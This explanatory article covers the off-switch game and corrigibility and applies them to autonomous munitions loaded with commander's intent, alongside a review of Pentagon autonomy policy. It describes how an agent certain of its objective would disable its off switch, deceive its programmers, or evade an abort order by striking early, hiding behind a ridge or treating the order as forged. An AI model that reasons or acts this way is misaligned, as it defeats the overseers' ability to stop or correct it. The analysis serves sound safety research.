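# The off-switch game and fixed commander's intent: does an AI agent still defer when its mission objective is settled in advance?

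## The shutdown problem, assistance games and commander's intent

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that a human can switch off, but that can disable the switch before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that the machine gains by leaving the switch alone, provided that it is unsure what the human wants and that the human decides reasonably well. The machine has this incentive because it is still learning what its objective should be. Armed forces that expect an enemy to jam their radio links have a use for a different machine, one that is given a clear, fixed objective before takeoff so that it can carry on when nobody can reach it.

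### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. Economists describe such choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. They describe the agent's beliefs with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, with the probabilities adding up to one. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. When it receives new evidence, it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the possibilities under which that evidence was more likely.

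Real machines only approximate this picture. The usual argument for using it anyway comes from a theorem in economics. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explained it in *AGI-08 Talk* with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and fuel, and never ends up better off by his own preferences. An agent whose choices do not fit some utility function and some set of probabilities can suffer losses of this kind, so a system able to improve itself would have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

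Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch coffee. Its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press its off switch on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch working has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling the switch has an expected utility of 1, provided that doing so always works and loses no utility. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function places no value on its own existence.

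Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, condenses the argument in his lecture slides to a syllogism about a robot that must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead. The best-known wording, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*. Omohundro (2008) made the argument before that wording appeared, using the example of a chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives* lists self-protection among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The others include acquiring resources and keeping one's goal unchanged, since a chess robot with a new goal will play less chess.

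Some critics of this claim held that a machine would fight shutdown only if someone programmed it to value its own survival. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) recalls that others called the idea anthropomorphic or said that it held only for evolved creatures. Neither objection applies to the coffee arithmetic, which uses only a goal and a forecast. The arithmetic does assume that the agent can foresee its own shutdown and has some means of preventing it, and Omohundro allows exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

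### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the property that such an agent lacks. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they list four minimum requirements:

- It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least report the damage.
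- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

The off-switch game takes up only a part of this list, mainly the matter of turning the system off.

Soares and colleagues also argued that realising its makers had meant something else would not give even a highly intelligent machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose an agent maximises a function U and learns that its programmers intended a different function, U*. It still judges every action by U, and by that measure letting them install U* is a bad outcome.

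Soares and colleagues then studied the simplest form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down, and called this the shutdown problem. The natural fix is a utility function in two parts, which scores the agent on its ordinary goal unless the button is pressed, and on shutting down if it is. But the shutdown score is hard to set. If finishing the job is worth 10 and an obedient shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping the programmers from pressing the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent gains by getting them to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down.

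Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives in the simple case and leaves the agent indifferent to the button. But as Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the lecture slides *The Off Switch*, an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve the ability to shut it down. No proposal that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

### Assistance games and the off-switch idea

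Hadfield-Menell traces the difficulty to a mismatch between the designer's uncertainty and the fixed utility function she gives the machine. When she builds the machine, she does not know whether she will later want to stop it, which is why she needs an off switch. But the utility function already implies whether the machine does better running or stopped, so she has to commit to an answer in advance.

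An assistance game removes the commitment. The human and the machine are two players who share one payoff, the human's utility. She knows this utility well enough to act on it, although she may be unable to write it down. The machine starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be, and learns more by watching what she does. Russell's 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* presents the same design to general readers as three principles: the machine's sole purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from the choices people make.

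Learning from choices is another use of Bayes' rule. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. Someone who prefers coffee makes it on nine mornings in ten, while someone who prefers tea makes coffee on two in ten. When the robot sees her make coffee, its probability that she prefers coffee rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. Because its objective is to give her what she prefers, it has learned something about that objective. A robot with the fixed goal of serving tea could learn where the coffee is from the same event, but nothing about its objective.

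The off-switch idea applies this to shutdown. The machine is considering an action that it thinks is probably good for the human. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or show her what it proposes and wait. If it waits and she lets it proceed, her permission is evidence that the action is good, and the machine has lost nothing by waiting. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action is bad, and a machine whose only aim is her good does better by stopping. So it has a reason to wait and leave the switch working, which is called deference. A lightning strike that cut the power would give it no such reason because, unlike her decision, lightning does not depend on whether the action is good for her.

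Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about goals a year earlier and thought it too weak. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left to find out what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about how to produce satisfaction, but its programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction at all.

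### Commander's intent

Armies have long needed people to act well for a superior they cannot reach. The U.S. Army addresses this need with commander's intent, which its command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant to let subordinates achieve the commander's results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

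A statement of intent may have three components. The purpose explains why the operation is taking place, in terms broader than the unit's own mission and tied to the higher commander's aims. Key tasks are the significant activities the whole force must perform, such as controlling a piece of terrain or having a certain effect on the enemy. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over, for her own troops, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians there. The statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels of command down can remember.

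The idea rests on the limits of planning. Routes become impassable, units use up supplies faster than expected, and the enemy does something unforeseen. No commander can make every decision in a battle, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more. The manual traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who held that no plan is reliable much beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Its American example is a letter of April 1864, in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and push into the interior of the enemy's country. Grant explicitly declined to prescribe a plan of campaign, but he asked Sherman to send him one. Six days later Sherman replied with his plan, restating the aim in his own words and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to reinforce anyone else.

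So the doctrine fixes the purpose and lets subordinates choose the means. How much freedom they have depends on the operation, since an air assault needs much tighter synchronisation than a pursuit. The commander can delegate authority to decide but remains responsible for what her subordinates do with it. The exchange with Sherman also shows how much the arrangement depends on conversation. The Army wants commanders to deliver their intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can ask what it means.

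The commander's intent holds until she changes it. She starts planning with an initial version and may revise it as she learns more. The Marine Corps Association's article *Commander's Intent* describes a mission's purpose as enduring while its tasks change, but the commander is still expected to refine her intent as she understands the situation better. Matthew Corbett, an Army officer, also allows for changes in the version of commander's intent he proposes for drones in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Once his imaginary drone is back in contact, its operators retask it with the old intent or a new one.

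Under the doctrine, subordinates may and should depart from existing orders when those orders no longer make sense and the intent requires something else. This could mislead a designer of machines, because the permission applies only to orders that events have made outdated. It would be strange to read the doctrine as letting a lieutenant ignore a new command to halt because the morning's intent still looked achievable. The intent has force because a commander with authority issued it, and the command to halt comes from the same commander, who is now probably better informed.

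### A radar strike and an abort order

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to fly helicopters up a valley at dawn, but an enemy air-defence radar covers it. Her purpose is to open the valley to the helicopters. The key task is to destroy the radar, and the end state is a valley the helicopters can use, with the village near the radar unharmed. Before launch, her staff load this as the objective of a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds its target, and then dives into it. They leave the route, altitude and moment of attack to the munition.

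Twenty minutes later the munition receives an order to abort the attack. She may have sent it because the crew have towed the radar into the village, which is information the munition lacks, or because a ceasefire has begun and she no longer wants the radar destroyed at all. She may also have sent it by mistake after misreading a report, or the enemy may have forged it. The munition receives the same short signal in every case.

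The munition's options match those of the off-switch game. It can strike, hold and let the commander's decision take effect, or give up the mission unprompted and ditch in an empty field. A munition that can plan could disable its off switch without tampering with hardware, by attacking before the order arrives, flying behind a ridge where the radio does not reach, or classifying the message as enemy deception.

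A simple weapon stops when ordered because engineers write an abort command into its software and the software executes it. Soares and colleagues likewise say that programming a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is straightforward. The shutdown problem begins once the machine weighs the order against its objective. A lieutenant would stop because the commander has the authority to stop him, and because her order is evidence of what she now wants. A machine that only maximises the expected destruction of the radar has neither reason to stop. A machine that plays an assistance game has the second reason, as long as it treats its objective as a guess about what she wants and her orders as evidence about that guess.

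Military designers are reluctant to leave a munition uncertain of its objective because communications can be jammed, and a munition that must ask before it acts is useless when nobody can answer. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", and wrote that we had better be quite sure of the purpose we put into them. The commander in the valley may well have been sure at launch. If she gives the munition its objective with confidence, why should it still obey the abort order?

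## What military documents and field reports say about objectives set in advance

In their articles, military writers mostly answer this question by proposing rules. Before launch, the commander would decide what the machine may attack, where and for how long, and list the conditions under which it must stop. These proposals carry less weight than Pentagon policy, which already binds the designers of American weapons. But that policy doesn't show what drones in Ukraine do once they lose contact with their operators.

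### Loading intent before launch

In an article published by the Modern War Institute in July 2025, Corbett proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent to fall back on. On most drones, the operator flies the aircraft, works the camera and guides the final approach to the target over a radio link, so an enemy who jams the link makes the drone useless. Some units in Ukraine avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable. A smaller number of drones fly without an operator, but they follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks when the mission changes.

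His case study is a fictional reconnaissance mission. A ground unit has to find certain enemy systems so that artillery can destroy them. Before launch, the staff load each drone with a list of these systems in order of importance and a set of areas where they expect to find them. Jamming cuts the link soon after takeoff, and the drones switch to their preprogrammed key tasks:

1. Each drone flies to the listed areas in sequence. If the enemy is jamming GPS as well, it works out its position from motion sensors and by mapping its surroundings.
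2. Its software scans the camera's video for objects that match the target list.
3. When it finds a match, it estimates the target's grid coordinates from its own position and some trigonometry.
4. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until the link returns and it can transmit the coordinates.

The operators can then give it new tasks. The drone returns because the coordinates are useless until somebody receives them, though going back to the people who can redirect it looks like deference. A drone tasked with destroying the target itself could do so without regaining contact, so the task would give it no reason to return. Corbett notes that his example required no lethal force from the drone, and he leaves the lethal case to existing policy.

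The drone in the example also receives only part of what an officer would call intent. Corbett treats the key tasks as the most important component for machines because they are discrete and easy to turn into machine instructions. He would also load the end state as discrete instructions. The case study leaves out the purpose, which lets a lieutenant recognise that his tasks have stopped making sense. A drone with lists of targets and places cannot detect that the commander no longer needs those targets found.

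Corbett was writing in his own name, and his example is not based on any Army programme. He says that the necessary techniques exist but that no single military drone combines them. Researchers have shown that software can extract tasks from written statements of intent, though little of that work deals with military orders.

QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay in which Petraeus, a retired American general, and Flanagan plan for whole formations of autonomous machines. They expect "autonomy from launch", meaning that systems work on their own from the start of a mission and, when cut off, choose among actions the commander has authorised. They warn that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. The commander therefore does most of her work before launch. She has to state her intent precisely enough for a machine,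 including which actions it may take, which it may not, and what it should do in conditions she did not anticipate. She might let it strike armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. She also sets the mission's boundaries, time limits, targets and abort criteria. While communications last, people monitor the mission and can retask the machines or abort.

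An abort criterion is a condition that the machine checks for itself, so it works when the link is down, but it covers only what the staff thought of in advance. An abort order needs a link, but it lets the commander respond to events that nobody foresaw. In the hypothetical radar strike, the staff could forbid any attack close to houses. If the radar's crew then towed the radar into the village, the munition's sensors might detect the houses, and it would stop without being told. But no sensor on the munition can detect a ceasefire, so it would need the commander's order to stop for one.

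Petraeus and Flanagan want both safeguards, and they want designers to preprogram fail-safes instead of assuming them. They also leave some judgements to people, such as whether to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose. Their worst case is an exchange in which each side's machines respond to the other's within minutes, and both sides escalate without any commander deciding to. A commander would then have the least time to send an abort order, just when she most needed it to work. The essay assumes that a machine that receives the order will obey it. Whether abort criteria give a planning machine any reason to obey depends on how its objective scores a mission that stops early.

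Army officers have also used the term "commander's intent" when describing drones that would need fewer soldiers to operate. Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* reported from an Army conference in October 2025, where Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division complained that a drone ambush takes four soldiers: one to fly the drone, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up the antennas. He said AI would start to help once soldiers could fly drones "by command, not by pilot" and the drones could "understand commander's intent". On the same panel, Major General Clair Gill, whose team had finished a draft of the Army's drone strategy, said that operators program a drone and tell it what to do, and the algorithms then execute the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion".

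The two generals' remarks describe different machines. One understands intent, as a subordinate would, and can tell when an instruction no longer serves that intent, while the other executes instructions with discipline and would carry on even then. The remarks don't establish which one the Army would accept as good enough.

Petraeus and Flanagan also complained that the United States had no doctrine for autonomous formations and no force to develop it. The Pentagon has since begun to address the lack of a force. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September 2026 to prepare a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. A day later the Army told its units to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles, among other systems, by fiscal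 year 2028. In December the command was still a plan, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for establishing it.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive does not define. Apart from certain defensive and non-lethal systems, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this requirement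 if there is an urgent military need.

The rule most relevant to preloaded objectives requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

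The Department of Defense's 2012 version of this rule set only a time limit. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two texts line by line and noted that the 2023 version added a limit on area and softened the testing requirement from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" (Scharre, 2023). The 2012 text required a weapon that could not finish in time to stop or "seek" human input before continuing, while the 2023 text requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A jammed weapon can still seek input but cannot obtain it, so the current wording, read literally, requires it to stop.

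That option applies only when the weapon cannot complete the engagement within its limits. The directive has no rule for lost links, and losing the link is not in itself a reason to stop. Suppose the commander in the valley gives her munition thirty minutes to find and destroy the radar, and jamming begins after ten. The munition may carry on because it is still within its limits. If it has not found the radar when the thirty minutes end, it must give up, because nobody can extend the time. She could make a working link one of the limits, but then any enemy with a jammer could end the mission.

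The department counts degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure", and it requires designers to keep the probability and consequences of failures low. It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. So it asks designers to plan for a lost link but lets them decide what the weapon does when that happens.

The closest thing to an off switch in the policy is a principle the Pentagon calls "governable". It is one of five ethical principles for military AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, and the 2023 directive applies all five to weapons. It requires the department to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

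An abort order often has nothing to do with unintended behaviour. When a ceasefire begins, the commander has to stop the munition over the valley even though it is working as its designers intended. Other parts of the directive help with this case. Every system must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate its functions, whether or not it is working as intended. The department also defines a class of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to that class.

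The Department of Defense directive covers, from the operator's side, much of what Soares and colleagues listed in their four requirements for corrigibility. Operators must be able to switch functions off. Before the system is fielded, testers must have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Anti-tamper mechanisms protect it from interference by unauthorised parties. The directive never mentions that the weapon itself might act to keep its operators from using these controls. Testers could look for this only under the general instruction to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

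The directive also exempts unarmed platforms. It would therefore not cover an unarmed version of Corbett's scout drone, even though the coordinates the drone brought back might lead directly to an artillery strike.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gave the deadline as 90 days, which would have expired in early September. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version unchanged. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

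Congress may also make the ability to interrupt autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The present directive requires it most clearly for one class of weapons. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang described the Senate text's path to final passage as uncertain.

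NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If the doctrine's forecast proves right, the human's role will shift from authorizing actions to interrupting them, and much more will depend on whether an abort order works.

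### Losing and regaining permission

Abort criteria and time limits determine when a weapon must stop. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli asks when it may start again. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may take without fresh human input. In his example, a loitering munition is flying inside an area its commander has approved when its datalink drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. A moment later, the link briefly returns, or a target track holds steady for a few seconds. If a single good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

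Oktenli's remedy is to withdraw a permission as soon as a single condition fails and restore it slowly. Restoring it requires sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or a combination of these suited to the mission. Engineers call this kind of lag hysteresis. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid switching repeatedly around 20.

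He proposes developing the rule in four steps. Designers first specify what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. They then make the weapon lose a permission as soon as a condition fails and regain it only on lasting evidence of recovery. Third, they tie each regained permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if, for example, the target track or the software version changes before the weapon acts. Finally, testers subject the recovery rule to pulsed interference and plot how the weapon's permissions change.

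An enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions has a reason to jam all the time. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon with full permissions when its evidence is bad doesn't defeat the jamming either. He wants planners to settle in advance what a jammed weapon can still usefully do, such as navigate, keep track of a target, relay data or return to a set area. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. This gives the enemy less reason to jam, though jamming would still provide some protection. That may well be acceptable near a village, and Oktenli accepts that a defensive system facing a mass attack would need a different rule.

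He is concerned with degraded evidence and doesn't work through what a weapon should do with an abort order of doubtful origin. The same asymmetry would suit that case, because a munition that obeys a forged order to stop loses one mission, while one that obeys a forged order to resume may kill people the real commander was trying to protect. Messages would still need to be authenticated, since an enemy who could forge stop orders at will would have an easy defence.

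### What drones in Ukraine do without a link

According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukrainian operators now routinely launch systems knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof their links within minutes. When that happens, machines on both sides increasingly switch to onboard programming and continue until an operator regains control or the mission is complete. Petraeus and Flanagan describe this in general terms and don't name the systems or estimate how often it happens. They write that thousands of drones can find and strike targets with the help of AI, among millions that people fly by remote control.

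Petraeus and Flanagan's most striking example of a battle without soldiers depended on working communications links. In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones, in what was reportedly the first offensive operation of its kind. Operators in separate places watched shared video and manually set the order of every move. The machines did not communicate with one another. The brigade lost none of them to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications.

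Just Security describes two cases that come closer to a preloaded objective. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal, pick out and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact, so it could finish the attack without an operator.

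The other case is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, its objective is entirely preloaded. But that description comes from one side of the war, and outside observers have trouble distinguishing what a drone's software decided from what its crew decided before launch. The same difficulty arose with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 United Nations report described as attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes that reading and says a human carries out the drone's strike missions.

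How an army uses a drone depends on what the army allows as well as on what the drone can do. Just Security cites the Altius, an American drone that its maker, Anduril, markets as able to run a whole mission under supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to decide whether the drone should attack or abort.

The reports show that some drones in Ukraine continue their missions after losing their links, as their designers intended. There is reasonably good evidence that some can finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, but weaker evidence that any select their own targets. None of the reports describes what a drone did when its link came back and an operator told it to stop, so they leave open how such a drone would respond to an order that conflicted with its mission.

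### Rules about facts and doubts about the objective

These sources call for a weapon that responds to some kinds of doubt, but none calls for one that is unsure of its objective. Oktenli's munition loses permissions when it becomes less certain of its position or of what it is looking at. In Petraeus and Flanagan's example, the commander must confirm a strike near a hospital because a mistake there would have severe consequences. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot keep within its limits must stop or obtain input. In each case the machine stops or waits because staff foresaw that kind of situation and wrote a rule for it. If its sensors are clear, no hospital is near and time remains, it goes ahead, and no rule requires it to check whether the commander still wants the attack.

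Waiting for an operator's confirmation resembles the option to wait in the off-switch game, but the machine in the game waits because the human's decision is evidence about its objective. A weapon under these rules waits because a listed condition applies, and otherwise has no reason to consult the operator.

The preference for rules is practical, because lawyers and testers can examine a written condition before anyone uses the weapon. Oktenli emphasizes that legal review can then take place at human speed even if the weapon later acts at machine speed. A probability distribution over what a commander might want would be much harder to certify. But a rule works only if the machine can detect when the rule's condition holds. A ban on strikes near schools, for example, does not protect a school that the machine misclassifies as a warehouse. Jules Hurst, in a 2025 collection of articles from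 the Modern War Institute, warned that pattern-recognition software is reliable only in situations that resemble those it was trained in, and that it lacks the wider context to detect its own mistakes.

Documents of this kind also specify what a weapon must do but not how it must reach the decision. Three munitions could all turn away after thirty minutes for different reasons. The first runs a simple timer. The second plans its attack to maximise the chance of destroying the radar, with the time limit as a fixed constraint. The third tries to do what the commander wants and treats the limit as evidence of what that is. All three comply with the directive's rule on time, so a test of that rule would not distinguish them. The Department of Defense does require technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which might reveal the difference, but the requirement does not show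 what any audit found. The difference could matter well before the thirty minutes are up, because if the second munition's planning accounts for the chance of an abort order, it may choose the route behind the ridge and still turn away on time.

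## What the off-switch game proves

A munition that plans around the chance of an abort order will fly behind the ridge only if it expects to do better there than where the order can reach it. The off-switch game quantifies that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the game small enough to solve by hand, so a reader can see which assumptions make the agent defer and at what point it stops deferring.

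### Three moves and their payoffs

The machine moves first. It acts at once, which bypasses the human, waits for her decision, or switches itself off.

The off-switch game gives the machine the option of bypassing its operator, which no sensible engineer would offer. Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, that the aim was to understand a machine's incentive to accept oversight, and that this requires a model in which the machine can also choose to have no oversight.

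The payoffs depend on U, the actual value of the proposed action to the human. Switching the machine off has a payoff of zero. In the radar strike, U is negative if the radar is now in the village or a ceasefire has begun. The commander knows U, while the munition has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knew her utility function exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked "some key datum".

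| The munition's move | Payoff if she presses the switch | Payoff if she lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Strike at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so the munition has no interests of its own to protect. The model also needs a description of how the commander decides. Let π be the probability that she lets the strike proceed, which may depend on U. The incentive to defer is then

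Δ = E(πU) − max{E(U), 0}

where E stands for the expected value according to the munition's beliefs. E(πU) is the value of waiting, since the munition obtains U only when she permits the strike. The other term is the best it can do without her, which is to strike if the strike looks good on average and otherwise to switch itself off. When Δ is positive the munition waits, and when Δ is negative it does not.

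Suppose the munition estimates an 80 per cent chance that the strike is worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Striking at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2, so the munition would strike if left to itself.

### Why a random switch gives no reason to wait

Suppose first that the commander decides by rolling dice and lets 70 per cent of strikes proceed, regardless of their value. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the munition does better to strike, which has an expected value of 2. More generally, if the commander's decision is independent of U, π is a fixed number and waiting has an expected value of π × E(U). This cannot exceed the larger of E(U) and zero, and can equal it only when π is 0 or 1 or E(U) is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found when studying the shutdown problem.

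Uncertainty about the objective gives an agent a reason to defer only if the agent can learn more about that objective. In the standard mathematical models of decision-making, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct behaves as if it were certain of their average, because the models assume it will never observe any evidence about which one is correct. The off-switch game drops that assumption. The human knows U, so the agent can learn about U from whether she switches it off. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he sees this as the main difference from the work of Soares and colleagues, whose agent cannot acquire any more information about its utility.

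### A commander who never errs

If the commander always decides correctly, she permits the strike when U is zero or more and aborts it when U is negative. Waiting then yields 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, for an expected value of 8. Δ is 8 − 2 = 6, which equals the expected harm she prevents, a 20 per cent chance of losing 30.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this to any belief about U. With an error-free human, Δ is the smaller of two amounts:

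- the expected benefit from the cases in which U is positive, which the machine would forgo by switching itself off (8 in the example);
- the expected harm from the cases in which U is negative, which it would cause by acting at once (6 in the example).

Neither amount can be less than zero, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the machine gives some probability to a positive U and some to a negative one, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly better.

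Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the proof to a theorem about the value of information. Free information can never lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well, because the agent can always act as it would have without the information. In the game, the commander's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the munition needs to know to choose between striking and switching itself off. The munition lets her decide instead of receiving the information and deciding itself, but the result is the same because she makes the choice it would make with her knowledge.

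The theorem still holds when the munition is highly confident. If it assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the strike being worth 10 and 0.1 per cent to its being worth −30, the incentive to defer, Δ, is still positive, at 0.03. But a small loss from waiting would outweigh that incentive, and the game assumes that waiting causes no loss. If a short delay gave the radar's crew time to drive away, and the munition put the expected loss at 0.05, it would strike without deferring. The game also assumes that the commander always answers, which designers of weapons for jammed battlefields cannot assume.

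### An agent that is already certain

The most important result for a preloaded objective is a corollary about a munition that is certain of the strike's value. Suppose it is certain that the strike is worth 10. It gets 10 by striking and expects 10π by waiting, so Δ = −10(1 − π). That is zero if she is sure to permit the strike and negative otherwise. A 1 per cent chance of an abort order makes waiting worse than striking by 0.1. If the munition is instead certain that the strike is worth −10, it gets 0 by switching itself off and expects −10π by waiting, so again it waits only if she is sure to decide correctly.

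Corollary 1 states that, whatever the value of U, an agent that is certain of it finds waiting optimal only if the human never errs. Even then, waiting only ties with the agent's best alternative, because the agent has nothing to learn from her. (The formula printed under the corollary swaps the cases for positive and negative U, which would make Δ positive for an agent that is certain of U. The corollary itself is correct and follows from the definition of Δ.) In the abstract of the 2017 conference version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an agent built in the usual way, which takes its reward function for granted, has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

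A munition that is certain of a value of 10 must count every abort order as an "error", because it rules out any fact that could make the order right. The commander may be aborting because of a ceasefire, but the munition gives that possibility a probability of zero. The corollary therefore applies even if the commander never actually makes a mistake. The munition has a reason to put itself beyond her control as soon as it believes that she might, for any reason, order it to stop.

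Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that an agent that knows precisely what the human wants, and thinks she may decide badly, should take steps to prevent the bad decision. In some cases this is plainly right, as in the original paper's example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler could hardly judge a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell also told AXRP that a system no longer needs an off switch if it has set up its reasoning correctly and has truly removed its uncertainty. But a munition that is wrongly certain does the same calculation and reaches the same answer.

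### A commander who sometimes errs

Real commanders fall somewhere between the dice and perfection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who rarely errs when much is at stake and often errs when the choice is close. The probability that she lets the action proceed is

π = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures human error in the same units as U. With β = 2, she wrongly aborts a strike worth 10 about 0.7 per cent of the time and a strike worth 2 about 27 per cent of the time. When U is exactly zero, she might as well toss a coin. As β falls towards zero her errors disappear, and as it grows without limit she tosses a coin every time, which brings back the random switch.

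The paper also assumes that the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean μ is the machine's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the machine is of that estimate. Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 splits the incentive to defer into a benefit and a cost:

Δ = σ² E(π′) − |μ| Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the machine would have done on its own. She might abort a strike that it favoured or permit one that it had decided against. The machine would lose |μ| Pr(C) if she made the same number of corrections at random. The benefit arises because her corrections are not random. π′ is the slope of her decision curve, or how much more likely she becomes to permit an action as the action gets better. Her corrections are worth more when the slope is steeper and the machine is more uncertain.

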